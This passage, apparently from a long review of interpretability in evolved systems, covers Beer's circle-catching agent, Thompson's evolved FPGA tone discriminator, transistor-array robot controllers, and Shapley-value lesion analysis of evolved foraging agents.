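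Beer could also explain how the last scan ends. Interneuron 9 drives the scans from left to right. In earlier scans it stays active until the object reaches the other side of the visual field, where sensory neurons inhibit it. In the last scan before a catch, interneuron 12 becomes active while interneuron 9 is still on, inhibits it and stops the agent. If this is right, disabling the connection from 12 to 9 just as a circle enters the still region should make the agent overshoot. Beer did this, and the agent avoided the circle with much the same movement it normally makes for a diamond, one scan later. This is much better evidence than an ordinary lesion that merely lowers the score, because he had predicted which mistake the agent would make.

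Beer found no detectors for circles or corners, no combination of interneurons that stood for width, and no obvious neural event corresponding to the decision. The same interneurons were active several times in both kinds of trial. In his view, their activity matters because of how it changes the agent's movement and sensitivity to later input, and calling it a representation would only cause confusion.

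He also acknowledges that nobody can fully visualise the 16-dimensional system and that he had analysed only one agent. No one had yet done a survey for this task like the one that found dynamical modules in thirty walkers.

### The same design evolved at MIT

Fitzpatrick's *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, a student course paper from MIT, provides a small part of that comparison. Fitzpatrick worked from the original 1996 description of the task, which left open how the agent told the shapes apart and suggested that it might distinguish smooth objects from pointed ones. He evolved new agents with the same network layout but a wider spread of rays, the outermost at 30° from the vertical instead of 15°. The first fully competent agent took several thousand generations to evolve.

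Every agent that Fitzpatrick evolved for the original task relied on width in some way. The one he analysed caught objects between about 20 and 30 units wide and avoided all others, so it avoided a circle enlarged to 42.4 units and caught a diamond shrunk to 30. When he tried to rule out this "hack" by giving both shapes the same width, the best agent he could evolve was not very robust. The original fitness function rewarded catching circles and avoiding diamonds, and measuring width was evidently easier than telling the shapes apart.

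To find out which sensors mattered, Fitzpatrick gave one sensor the readings it would have received from the other shape, while the remaining six responded to the real one. He didn't just disable the sensor because that also interferes with the agent's ability to find and follow the object, which makes a bad result hard to interpret. Only two sensors had much influence on whether the agent caught the object. If the object started on the right, these were the rightmost sensor and the one just left of centre.

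These two sensors were active at overlapping times for a diamond, but with a gap between them for a circle. By artificially changing the length of the gap, Fitzpatrick could make the agent do anything from fully approaching the object to fully avoiding it. Reducing every sensor to an on-off signal removed all information about distance but made the agent only slightly less efficient at catching. This agent therefore seems to detect an object's width from the timing of the two signals as it moves beneath the object.

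Recordings of the interneurons were much less helpful, because every interneuron's activity correlated with the object's width. One might expect this when every sensor feeds every interneuron and the interneurons all feed one another. Fitzpatrick therefore gave each interneuron a "kick", a sudden small change in its state, at different times. Kicking three of the five had little effect at any time, but kicking either of the other two between about steps 50 and 100 made the agent treat a diamond as a circle. Switching the shape in mid-fall likewise had an effect only if done early enough. For objects on the other side, the mirror-image interneurons were the sensitive ones.

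Fitzpatrick thought that the original agent probably used width too, but he warned that evolution might have found a different strategy. The 2003 analysis confirmed his guess about width. This is good evidence that the task favours width as a cue, since the two studies tested different agents with different sets of rays. Width is also an easy cue to explain, because a side corner makes an object wider, which an agent can detect with very coarse vision.

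His other results don't transfer as easily. His agent had one sensitive period, while Beer's went back and forth until late in the fall. His avoided every object he tried between about 30 and 60 units wide, while Beer's caught some that were 40 or 51 units wide. The second agent's still region depends on at least five rays, so there is no reason to assume that it compares the timing of just two. The kicks show which neurons were sensitive in one agent, but not which would be in the other. As with the Sussex robots C1 and C2, the mechanisms may differ, even though both controllers here use the same cue.

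### Does a dynamical account explain anything?

Some philosophers doubt that descriptions in terms of paths and attractors explain behaviour at all. Their usual example is a model by Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz of people wagging both index fingers:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

φ measures how far the fingers are out of step. At 0° they point inward and outward together, and at 180° they move in parallel, like windscreen wipers. The ratio b/a falls as people move their fingers faster. Small deviations from 0° always die away, but those from 180° grow at the rate a − 4b, so the parallel movement is stable only while b/a is above one quarter. The model correctly predicts that people who start with the parallel movement and speed up will suddenly switch to the other one. It also correctly predicts that they won't switch back when they slow down, but its equation contains nothing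 about nerves or muscles.

*The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (Kaplan and Craver, 2011) argues that such a model only redescribes the behaviour unless there is a plausible mapping between its elements and those of the mechanism. It holds that successful prediction isn't enough, since a falling barometer predicts rain without explaining it. *In Defense of Dynamical Explanation* (Nolen, 2013) questions whether everyday cases like this settle the matter for scientific models, which researchers may fit to one set of data and then use to predict another.

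The circle-catching agent is a good test because its analysis has both kinds of content. The picture of the two bundles is close to what Kaplan and Craver would call redescription, even though it correctly predicted two new peaks. Beer himself went on to the next level to find out how the bundles arise.

Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, uses the rest of the analysis to argue that some dynamical explanations are mechanistic. On his reading, the scanning is produced by a mechanism with two interacting parts, the agent with its network and the environment with its falling object. The map describes how the agent responds to the environment, and the paths across it describe how the agent's movement changes what it senses next. The neurons explain why the agent responds as it does, just as an organ's cells explain what the organ contributes. Part of this mechanism lies outside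 the agent, which is unusual for a mechanism of perception. Zednik thinks this is right because the network produces no scanning unless something moves in front of it.

A serious objection to dividing up such a system is that the agent's movement and its input change each other at the same time. Zednik quotes Michael Wheeler's argument that the more a system's parts continuously influence one another, the harder it is to say what each part contributes. Beer avoided this problem by mapping what the agent would do if the object stayed still. The object keeps moving, so the map is only approximate, and he had to add the neurons' lag to explain the final catch. The map still predicted roughly where new errors would appear, which suggests that mutual influence makes the division harder but doesn't make it arbitrary.

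In *Mechanistic and non-mechanistic varieties of dynamical models in cognitive science*, Gervais (2015) argues that Zednik is wrong to treat law-like prediction and mechanism as alternatives, because a model can offer both. Gervais adds that dynamical models without a mechanism can still provide understanding. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Ross (2014) argues that one such model explains something about neurons without fitting the mechanists' scheme. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, think models like the circle-catching agent can be genuinely explanatory because they provide dynamical explanations. On the mechanists' side, Kaplan, in *Moving parts*, sees no conflict and regards dynamical explanations as naturally belonging to mechanistic ones.

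For this agent, the disagreement is mostly about what to call the explanation. The variables at the second and third levels are positions, velocities and the activity of particular neurons, so the account meets Kaplan and Craver's condition. But the 16 equations met it before anyone had analysed them, because the equations define a simulated agent and the mapping is therefore guaranteed. Someone could have had all the equations, with every weight, and still not have known that the agent sorted objects by width. This doesn't refute Kaplan and Craver, who put forward the mapping as a necessary condition, but it does show that a correct list of parts and interactions may explain very little until someone works out which of them matter and when. The mathematics of dynamical systems was useful for that work, but using it doesn't commit anyone to a theory. Beer says in *On the Proper Treatment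 of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* that the bare idea of a dynamical system is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything.

### Following the information instead

Such an agent can also be analysed by measuring how much information its neurons' activity carries about the objects. In 2015, Beer and Paul Williams published both this kind of analysis and a dynamical one, using agents evolved for a harder task. The agent first stays still while one object falls. A second object then falls, and the agent has to catch it if it is smaller than the first and avoid it if it is larger. The network must therefore keep some trace of the first object's size after that object has gone.

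Beer and Williams used mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the first object has one of four equally likely sizes. Identifying the size takes two yes-or-no answers, or two bits. A neuron that is always on after the two larger sizes and always off after the two smaller ones provides one bit, while a neuron whose activity is unrelated to size provides none. Beer and Williams calculated how mutual information changed over time in each neuron. This showed which neurons had information about the first object when it had finished falling, and how the network later combined that information with information about the second object to give the two objects' relative size.

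For the dynamical analysis, they again asked where the network would settle if its input stopped changing. Early in the second object's fall there was one attractor, whatever the size of the first object. Later, a bifurcation produced two attractors, one associated with catching and one with avoiding, and the network's paths separated into two groups. One neuron provided the most information about relative size when these groups were furthest apart, so both analyses place the clearest difference between the objects at the same point in the fall.

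In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer describes the two theories as different mathematical "lenses" for studying the same system. They are useful for different questions. A dynamical analysis can follow one trial and show how each state leads to the next. Mutual information is undefined for a single trial, because it depends on how a neuron's activity varies across many objects. It can show that a neuron's activity distinguishes large objects from small ones, but not how that activity arose.

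Measuring information also can't show whether the rest of the network uses it. In Fitzpatrick's agent, all five interneurons carried some information about width, but perturbing three of them made little difference to what the agent did. An analyst who had only measured information might have concluded that all five played a role in the decision.

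## A circuit evolved on a chip to tell two tones apart

Beer could write down all 16 equations for the circle-catching agent because he had invented both the agent and its surroundings. Nobody has such equations for a circuit that evolved in real silicon. Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes one that tells a low tone from a high one. In 1999, Thompson and Paul Layzell explained most of how it works and narrowed the rest down to one small physical effect, but the circuit has still become the standard example of an evolved device that nobody can explain.

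### A hundred logic cells and no clock

Thompson worked at Sussex with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of small logic cells. Bits in the chip's memory determine what each cell computes and which neighbours it takes signals from, so a computer can change the circuit by rewriting those bits. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. Each genotype was a string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell. No setting could damage the chip, so the search could try any of them.

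The input was a square wave, which jumps between a low and a high voltage, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz (1,000 or 10,000 cycles a second). The output had to be a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other. A clock to time the wave would have made this trivial, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any components outside the chip, and many people thought the task was impossible. A cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), whereas one cycle of the slower wave takes a million nanoseconds.

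Leaving out the clock changes how the cells behave. A logic gate is an amplifier with very high gain, so its output usually goes all the way to one of two voltages, which engineers treat as 0 and 1. They normally let signals feed back to earlier gates only at set moments, such as the ticks of a clock, so that every gate settles before its inputs change again. Without this restriction, a loop of gates is a dynamical system whose voltages change continuously, rather like a CTRNN, and a diagram of 0s and 1s may not describe it correctly.

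Thompson tested every candidate on the chip itself instead of in a simulation, so selection could favour any physical effect that improved the score, whether or not an engineer would have thought of it. The computer loaded a genotype, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage during each burst. The score was essentially the difference between the two tones' averages, whichever was higher. Thompson calibrated the formula so that a circuit that only copied its input would score zero. Each test took 5 seconds, so 5,000 generations of 50 genotypes took about two weeks.

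The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations the best one did little more than copy its input. By generation 1,100 its output was almost steady for the lower tone, but 300 generations later the waveforms were irregular. By generation 2,800, apart from some rapid flickering, the output was low for the lower tone and high for the higher one, the reverse of the earlier pattern. The last rare spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

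### Cells that mattered without being connected

Thompson first traced every path that could lead to the output, which eliminated about half the cells and wires. A program then picked cells at random and clamped them, fixing each cell's output at 0 or 1, which is the electronic version of a lesion. If the score fell, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another. Some clamps did too little harm for the program to detect, although several together had a noticeable effect. In these cases Thompson watched the output on an oscilloscope for several minutes, looking for occasional spikes. This left a working core of 32 cells.

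A few of the cells that Thompson couldn't clamp without harming the circuit, shaded grey in his diagram, had no path to its output. Clamping one of the grey cells in the top left corner caused only some unwanted pulses or a short delay, but clamping the one at the bottom right severely degraded the circuit, even though that cell's output wasn't connected to anything. In 1997 Thompson could only suggest that the grey cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

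Thompson also tested how temperature affected the circuit. It worked perfectly over the 10-degree range in which it had evolved. At about 31°C, near the middle of that range, the output was steadily high for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and steadily low for any below 1.6 kHz. Between those limits, it alternated rapidly between high and low. Heating or cooling the chip shifted the limits. When he warmed the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt bulb, the output for the higher tone occasionally dropped to zero. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip fell to 23.5°C, the output for the lower tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts.

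The best genotype scored about 7% lower when it was moved to a different part of the same chip. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the population had a perfect circuit again.

### Nothing happens during the pulse

Thompson and Layzell listed tactics for analysing circuits like this. Recording a working circuit's inputs and outputs mostly confirms that it does its job, so they recommended probing signals inside it or running it in abnormal conditions, for example with unusual inputs, at a different supply voltage or with parts replaced. An analyst can also apply mathematics to the parts that allow it, simulate the circuit, or rebuild it from other components. Power consumption is informative because this type of chip uses power mainly when its internal voltages change, and a radio receiver outside the chip can sometimes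 detect rapid changes. The ancestor in which a behaviour first appeared may be easier to understand than its more refined descendant, and slightly different relatives in the same population can help too.

They began by drawing the circuit as an ordinary logic diagram with three parts, which they called A, B and C. The diagram contained feedback loops without a clock, so it was unlikely to explain the circuit's behaviour completely, but it helped explain what happened while the input wave was high. Many of the gates were types, such as AND and OR, in which one input can make the other irrelevant. If one input of an AND gate is 0, its output is 0 whatever the other input is, so a signal going round a loop through that gate stops there. Whenever the input wave was high, a cascade of such gates cut every loop in parts A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in these parts had fixed values,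 which they kept until the wave went low again.

Part C produces the output. It contains a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of two signals. While part B is static, the multiplexer passes on part C's own output, which returns after about 9 nanoseconds. The signal is inverted an even number of times along the way, so its value comes back unchanged. Such a loop can oscillate for a while, but it normally settles on one value and holds it.

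Thompson and Layzell then found that the output changed only just after the wave went from high to low. They also tried single pulses, which the search had never used. The output went high after a pulse of 50 microseconds (millionths of a second), which is how long the wave stays high in each cycle at 10 kHz. It went low after a pulse of 500 microseconds, the equivalent at 1 kHz. The length of the low phases made no difference. The circuit therefore responds to how long its input has just been high, and only indirectly to frequency. The limits from 1997 imply that at 31°C the output goes high after pulses shorter than about 110 microseconds and low after pulses longer than about 310 microseconds.

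| Time | Input | Parts A and B | Part C and the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 nanoseconds of a pulse | high | all loops break and the gates take fixed values | holds its last value |
| Rest of the pulse, up to 50 or 500 microseconds | high | static | static |
| First 200 nanoseconds after the pulse | low | part A starts to oscillate, differently after long and short pulses | may oscillate briefly, then goes high after a short pulse or low after a long one |
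| Rest of the low phase | low | can go on oscillating | holds the new value |

The puzzle is how the behaviour in the second row leads to that in the third. Even a short pulse lasts 2,500 times as long as parts A and B take to become static. Nothing in the circuit switches during almost all of the pulse, yet the output 200 nanoseconds after the pulse ends depends on how long it lasted.

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe, so they checked it in several ways. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also connected internal signals, one at a time, to an external pin. Some probes changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it working, but the researchers observed at least one signal from every feedback loop while the circuit was still telling long pulses from short ones, and they saw no activity during the pulse. Extremely brief spikes might have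 circulated without showing up at the pin, so they built a spike detector from two spare cells on the chip. It detected nothing in any of the loops.

They also simulated the circuit with many different delays and stray capacitances, but the simulated circuit never distinguished the pulses and became static within a few tens of nanoseconds. Next they built the circuit from separate small chips, copying the way the FPGA implements its gates and the relative delays between them. This version didn't work either, and showed no activity during a pulse. Both copies matched the logic diagram, so they failed because they lacked some property of the original chip that the diagram leaves out.

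Finally, Thompson and Layzell went back through the evolutionary run to find the first circuit that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated steadily at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. In neural network terms, the circuit had two cyclic attractors. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, so logic alone could not explain the improvement. The mutations between them had changed only details such as where a cell took an input that its function ignored.

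### What they could explain and what they couldn't

Part A of the final circuit has similar pairs of oscillations. When the input goes low and the loops close again, part A starts to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation depend on whether the pulse was long or short. Parts B and C turn this difference into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell explained this step in detail and reproduced it in a simulation.

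The same work found that the delays on the connections from part A to parts B and C are crucial, and that every grey cell lies on or next to the path of these signals. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells on the chip. The grey cells therefore seem to fine-tune the timing of signals that pass close by, which would explain how disconnected cells can affect the circuit's decision.

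The one step left unexplained was how the length of the pulse sets the state in which part A starts. Thompson and Layzell had ruled out any activity in the circuit during the pulse, including circulating spikes and slow beats between fast oscillations. They had also ruled out the chip warming itself and metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1 before it settles. They guessed that a small, unintended capacitance somewhere on the chip slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but they couldn't confirm it.

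As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a stray charge drains away during the pulse with a time constant of 200 microseconds. After 50 microseconds, 78% of it is left, and after 500 microseconds, only 8%. The logic values all stay the same, but part A starts from a different voltage in each case. That difference could determine which of the two oscillations it enters, just as the self-exciting neuron ends up on or off depending on which side of 4 its state starts on.

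The temperature tests fit this guess. On the hot chip, the output sometimes went low during the higher tone, so the circuit was treating some short pulses as long. On the cool chip, it was treating some long pulses as short. Charge leaking faster from a warmer chip would explain both errors, but so could almost any process that speeds up with heat.

### Why the circuit was unlikely to misbehave later

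An engineer who wants to use such a circuit needs to know whether it will keep working for months, and half-second tests can't show that. Even a simple dynamical system can behave normally for a long time and then switch to a different kind of behaviour with no outside cause. Thompson and Layzell judged this highly unlikely for the tone discriminator. Every time the input goes high, the gates in parts A and B return to the same fixed values within 20 nanoseconds. With the lower tone this happens a thousand times a second, so a harmful pattern of activity can't build up over hours or days.

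The reset can't erase everything, since something on the chip has to preserve the length of the pulse. This unknown quantity might drift from one pulse to the next, but the circuit recognised pulses correctly with as little as 200 nanoseconds of low input on either side, which suggests that earlier pulses leave little trace. The reset also doesn't protect against ageing or changes in temperature, so an engineer would have to test for their effects separately. Within those limits, the argument doesn't require knowing what stores the pulse length.

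### The circuit in popular accounts

In his New Scientist article *Creatures from primordial silicon*, Davidson (1997) promised readers "a lean, mean machine that nobody understands". This was fair at the time, because the analysis came two years later. Discover's *Evolving A Conscious Machine* said the workings of one of Thompson's circuits bordered on the incomprehensible.

Similar descriptions continued after 1999. In *Evolutionary Computing Via FPGAs*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, fm6 (2001) found it scary that Thompson "cannot explain exactly how the chip works". The word "exactly" makes this true, but few readers would have guessed how much he could explain by then.

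Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* gives the number of working cells as 37 and claims that disabling any one of five disconnected cells stopped the chip from distinguishing the tones. In Thompson's own tests, most of the harm came from one grey cell, and clamping those in the top left corner had very little effect. Lehman and colleagues report that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory, and attribute the grey cells' effect to electromagnetic coupling. But the circuit tolerated a range of 10 degrees, and just outside that range it made only occasional errors. Electromagnetic coupling was one of two mechanisms that Thompson suggested in 1997, and the later analysis showed that the grey cells affect the delays.

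Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) concludes from the story that a circuit is hard or even impossible to fully verify if people can't fully understand it or re-create it on their own. That may well be right, but Thompson and Layzell had good grounds for ruling out one important kind of failure even though they couldn't re-create their circuit. Engineers often need an answer to a specific question, such as whether a circuit can fail in a particular way, more than they need a complete explanation.

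### The same experiment on other chips

Xilinx, which made Thompson's chip, discontinued it soon after these experiments. Manufacturers kept the configuration formats of later chips secret, so researchers couldn't evolve circuits this way on a new FPGA for nearly two decades, until others reverse-engineered the format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern chip.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, measured how much nominally identical chips of this type differ. They loaded a simple hand-designed oscillator onto four chips in the same room, and it ran at 9.503, 9.912, 9.538 and 9.365 MHz, a spread of almost 6%. The oscillator's frequency depends on how long a signal takes to pass through its cells, so these delays must differ from chip to chip by a similar amount.

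Differences of this size can stop an evolved circuit from working. Whitley and colleagues also evolved an oscillator on one chip, selecting for a certain number of pulses per second, and then loaded it onto three others. It produced no output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz, on the third. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the oscillator's frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, but the oscillator recovered when the chip cooled. The tone discriminator was robust by comparison, losing 7% of its score when Thompson moved it to another part of its chip.

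Whitley and colleagues also tried to recreate the tone discriminator, and *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports that they succeeded with a version of Thompson's experiment adapted to the iCE40. The new set-up could reconfigure the chip over 130 times as often as previous approaches. Their success means that the task doesn't require anything unique to the discontinued chip. But we can't tell from the new circuit what stored the pulse length in the old one, because the two may work differently, as the Sussex robots C1 and C2 did.

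*Evolution in Materio* describes a tone discriminator evolved in liquid crystal that tells 100 Hz from 5 kHz, although some attempts to evolve one failed. Analysing it would be harder than analysing the chip, because liquid crystal has no gates to draw in a logic diagram.

### Robots controlled by a transistor array

*Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, 2020) describes how a later Sussex team that included Thompson used evolved hardware to control robots. Their chip had a 16 × 16 grid of transistors, and the search could set the transistors' dimensions and connections. Six proximity sensors and, for the visual tasks, five evolved visual sensors sent voltages to the chip, and two output voltages drove the robot's wheels. During evolution, the physical chip controlled a simulated robot.

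The robot first had to avoid obstacles, then approach a red rectangle beside a black one, and finally find the same target in a cluttered arena where it was out of sight from more than half the floor. All ten runs succeeded at every stage. The team tested one controller from each stage on a physical robot, and each controller scored between 93% and 96% of its simulation score.

To find out whether the transistors mattered or only the wiring between them, the team repeated the search with every transistor bypassed, so the chip could only connect sensors to motors. None of the ten runs had succeeded after 12,000 generations, and the best controllers they produced drove forward and crashed. The full chip typically produced a very good obstacle avoider after about 250 generations.

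Bypassing a transistor removes its ability to switch and amplify as well as its dynamics, meaning the way its voltages change over time, so this test alone doesn't show that the robots needed the dynamics. The team therefore tried an array of simulated units that switch at a threshold but have no dynamics, and every run failed. When they replaced these with units that respond gradually, like the neurons of a CTRNN, five out of ten runs evolved a successful obstacle avoider. A CTRNN with a layout chosen to suit the task succeeded in all ten runs, but took 1,806 generations on average, compared with 617 for the transistor chip. Husbands, Shim and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Evolutionary and Bio-inspired Adaptive Robotics*, take these results as evidence that the ability to shape a controller's internal dynamics helps evolution find good solutions.

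The dynamics were less essential to a finished obstacle avoider. Garvie and colleagues could not measure voltages inside the array, so they analysed one avoider in a circuit simulator. A program removed cells at random as long as the motor voltages stayed close to their original values, which left 167 of the 256 cells. They found that every remaining transistor could stay permanently on or off, and they reduced the circuit to a network of ten resistors. An obstacle on the left slows the right wheel, which turns the robot away.

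When Garvie and colleagues fixed the transistors on the real chip in the same way, the controller still avoided obstacles, but it was slower, took a less efficient route and scored significantly lower. A circuit with no useful dynamics can therefore do the basic job. The bypass experiment shows what the search needed to find a good controller, but not every working controller necessarily needs it.

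The controller that found the target in the cluttered arena lost more of its performance when the team simplified it. They had to leave four transistors active, and on the real chip this version reached the target from everywhere except one quadrant of the arena. With resistors alone, the circuit succeeded only from the quadrant with the easiest starting positions. The resistor network still explains part of the behaviour. With all sensors at zero, its formulas give about 1.60 volts for the left motor and 1.53 for the right. A lower voltage makes a wheel turn faster, so the robot should curve to the left, as the original does when its sensors detect nothing. The subtler steering depends on changes over time or on interactions between sensors that the reduction removed.

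These controllers also depended on the details of their chip. In ten runs, the team evolved obstacle avoiders on the top half of the array, and all ten failed on the bottom half. When the team tested each candidate on both halves during evolution, all ten runs produced controllers that worked on both. In 1997, Thompson had suggested testing candidates on about ten chips from different batches, each at a different temperature. Such testing may make the results easier to explain as well as more reliable, since a controller that works on several chips can't depend on a quirk of any one of them.

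The performance of circuits on the transistor array could also drift slowly. Garvie and colleagues evolved circuits to recognise the spoken words "charge" and "move", and some got better the longer they ran, most likely because charge was building up on the chip. Their scores dropped suddenly when the team tested another circuit that happened to discharge the chip. Other circuits got worse after many tests. The team then began loading random configurations between tests, and every solution found after that kept its score over long evaluations.

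## Foragers among food and poison: finding out which neurons matter

Thompson found the working core of his tone discriminator by clamping its cells and watching what went wrong. Neuroscientists have long studied brains in a similar way, by relating damage to the abilities a patient or animal loses. Evolved networks are good for testing this method because an experimenter can disable any combination of parts and then restore them all. Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (1999), in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, applied this method to simulated agents that forage.

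### The arena and the agents

Each agent lived for 150 time steps in a walled arena of 30 by 30 squares. The program scattered 250 items of poison over the whole arena, but put all 30 items of food in a 10-by-10 zone in the south-west corner. An agent's score was the food it ate minus the poison it ate, divided by 30, so a perfect forager would have scored 1.

The agents started at random positions and could sense only their own square and the three squares ahead. Their sensors for walls and items didn't distinguish food from poison. A smell sensor did, but only for an item in the agent's own square, and it gave a random reading if that square was empty. An agent could step forward, turn or eat, but couldn't move while eating.

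Each controller had 15 to 50 neurons. Every neuron except the sensory ones received connections from all the others and from itself. The search set the strengths of these connections over 10,000 to 30,000 generations. Some agents also had a position sensor that gave their coordinates in the arena.

The task is difficult without a position sensor. An agent that always walks straight ahead misses most of the food, while one that stops to inspect every item rarely reaches the food zone, so both score close to zero. The best evolved agent scored 0.42, far above the best memoryless program the team could write and the best memoryless agent they could train by reinforcement learning, so the team suspected that the evolved agents had some kind of memory.

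### A neuron that switches between two kinds of behaviour

The most successful agents alternated between exploring and grazing. When exploring, an agent walked in straight lines and ignored items to either side. When grazing, it turned to inspect those items and stayed within a small area. In both modes, it ate any food it stepped on.

The team clamped neurons on or off and measured how the agents' behaviour changed. In the successful agents, a single neuron controlled the switch. They called it a command neuron, the biologists' term for a neuron whose activity sets off a whole pattern of behaviour. These are the results for one agent without a position sensor:

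| Command neuron | Steps to reach the food zone | Steps to return after leaving it | How often it turned to items at its side |
|---|---|---|---|
| working normally | 55.7 | 24.2 | 22.5% |
| held on | 53.5 | 93.7 | 17.1% |
| held off | 113.8 | 15.2 | 30.1% |

With the neuron held on, the agent explored wherever it was, so it found the food zone quickly but wandered off again, while with the neuron held off, it grazed wherever it was. The normal agent switched between these two behaviours. It found the zone almost as fast as the agent that always explored, and returned to it much sooner. Fixing the neuron in either state therefore produced an organised behaviour, not just a lower score.

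### The same map from two different mechanisms

In agents of both types, the command neuron was usually on outside the food zone and off inside it. A map of its average activity would suggest that it responds to the agent's location. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues tested this by moving the food.

Agents with a position sensor kept grazing in the old corner, and their scores fell almost to zero. In agents without one, the region where the neuron was off moved with the food. These agents also coped with two food zones, although they had evolved with only one. They grazed in the first until food became scarce, then explored and found the second.

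The agents without a position sensor relied on how recently they had eaten. Eating turned the command neuron off. It came back on after an irregular delay, 4.74 steps on average, and its strong connection to itself then kept it on until the next meal. An agent therefore kept grazing while it found food and soon left when it found none.

The network was deterministic. The irregular delay came from the scattered items and the smell sensor's random readings, which made the command neuron's input fluctuate until it happened to cross the threshold. This explains the surprising result that the agents did 10% worse when the team removed all the poison from the arena. They had evolved among 250 items of poison, and without it the neuron no longer kept track of the time since the last meal.

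The team then replaced the command neuron's activity with a simple rule, leaving the rest of the network alone. The rule turned the neuron off after a meal and at each later step turned it back on with one of two fixed probabilities, the higher one if the agent sensed a wall. With the best pair of probabilities, the agent scored 0.39, compared with 0.42 for the original. The rule therefore accounts for most of what the neuron contributes. The team attributed the difference to variations in the switching probability that the rule ignores.

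### When parts back each other up

In one agent, the team also clamped each interneuron in turn to its average activity. Only clamping the command neuron changed the score significantly. The other interneurons still mattered together, because their joint activity provided the fluctuating input that turned the command neuron back on. The team could summarise them as a single constant input when describing the two modes, but warned that an agent built this way would not work.

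Ruppin (2001), in *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents*, notes that lesioning one neuron at a time also misses neurons that back each other up. When the food zone was in the middle of the arena, the evolved agents walked in diagonals and still seemed to switch between modes, but no single command neuron was responsible for the switch.

Single lesions can be badly misleading. Suppose a network has three parts, and a behaviour needs part C and at least one of parts A and B. Removing only A or only B does no harm, because the other is still there, but removing C stops the behaviour. Judging by single lesions, only C matters, and an engineer who trusted them might remove both A and B, which would also stop the behaviour.

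Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, solved this problem with the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide the proceeds of cooperation fairly among the players. The experimenter starts with every part disabled and restores them one at a time, noting how much the performance changes at each step. A part's credit is its average effect over all possible orders:

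credit of i = (1/n!) · Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of parts, and the sum runs over all n! orders. S is the set of parts already restored when part i's turn comes, and v is the performance with only those parts working. Three parts have six orders:

| Order of restoring | Part that completes the behaviour |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
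| C, B, A | B |

C completes the behaviour in four of the six orders, so its credit is 2/3. A and B get 1/6 each. The three credits add up to 1, the performance of the intact network.

A related measure detects backup directly. It takes the credit two parts receive when the experimenter treats them as a single unit, and subtracts the credit each would receive with the other permanently disabled. As a unit, A and B receive 1/2, because the behaviour then needs both that unit and C. Each also receives 1/2 when the other is disabled. The result is 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1/2, and the negative sign means the two parts overlap. For A and C the result is +1/2, because A is useless without C.

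### What the method costs and what it leaves out

Testing every combination of n parts takes 2ⁿ tests, which is 8 for three parts, about a million for 20, and about 10¹⁵ for a forager with 50 neurons. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* therefore adapts the method to networks too large for anyone to test every combination.

One way to save work is to predict the results of some experiments instead of running them. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, applied the method to older experiments in which biologists had killed pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Eight pairs allow 256 combinations, but the biologists had tested only 31, so the team used a statistical model to predict the rest. The salt-sensing pair ASE received the most credit for all four attractants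 studied. Another pair, ASH, had negative credit, meaning that on average the worms would find the attractant more easily without it. This fits later experiments showing that ASH helps the worm avoid toxic chemicals. The exact shares are less certain, since the model explained only 65% to 80% of the variation in the measured results.

Researchers can also sample the orders at random. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, did this for a language model with 56 billion parameters. They treated each of its 256 "experts", which are large blocks of the network, as one part. Sampling 1,000 orders took just under nine days on one graphics processor. The method can therefore handle very large models if the parts are also large.

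Even exact credits don't show how a network works. A second network would have the same credits as the first if C provided two thirds of the performance and A and B a sixth each, whatever the other parts were doing. But in this second network, A and B wouldn't back each other up, and C could do something useful alone. The overlap measure distinguishes the two networks, since it is zero for every pair in the second, but it doesn't show what signals the parts exchange. To explain the foragers, the team had to find out what turned the command neuron on and off and how it affected the motors.

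### How much of its world an agent carries inside

Beer saw no use for the word "representation" in explaining his circle-catching agent. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, define it as something one can measure:

R = H(E : M | S)

R is how many bits of information an agent's inner states M provide about the state of the world E beyond what its current sensor readings S provide. Suppose a block is equally likely to be moving left or right, and the current readings are the same in both cases. A neuron that has stored the direction adds one bit to R, while one that only copies a current reading adds nothing.

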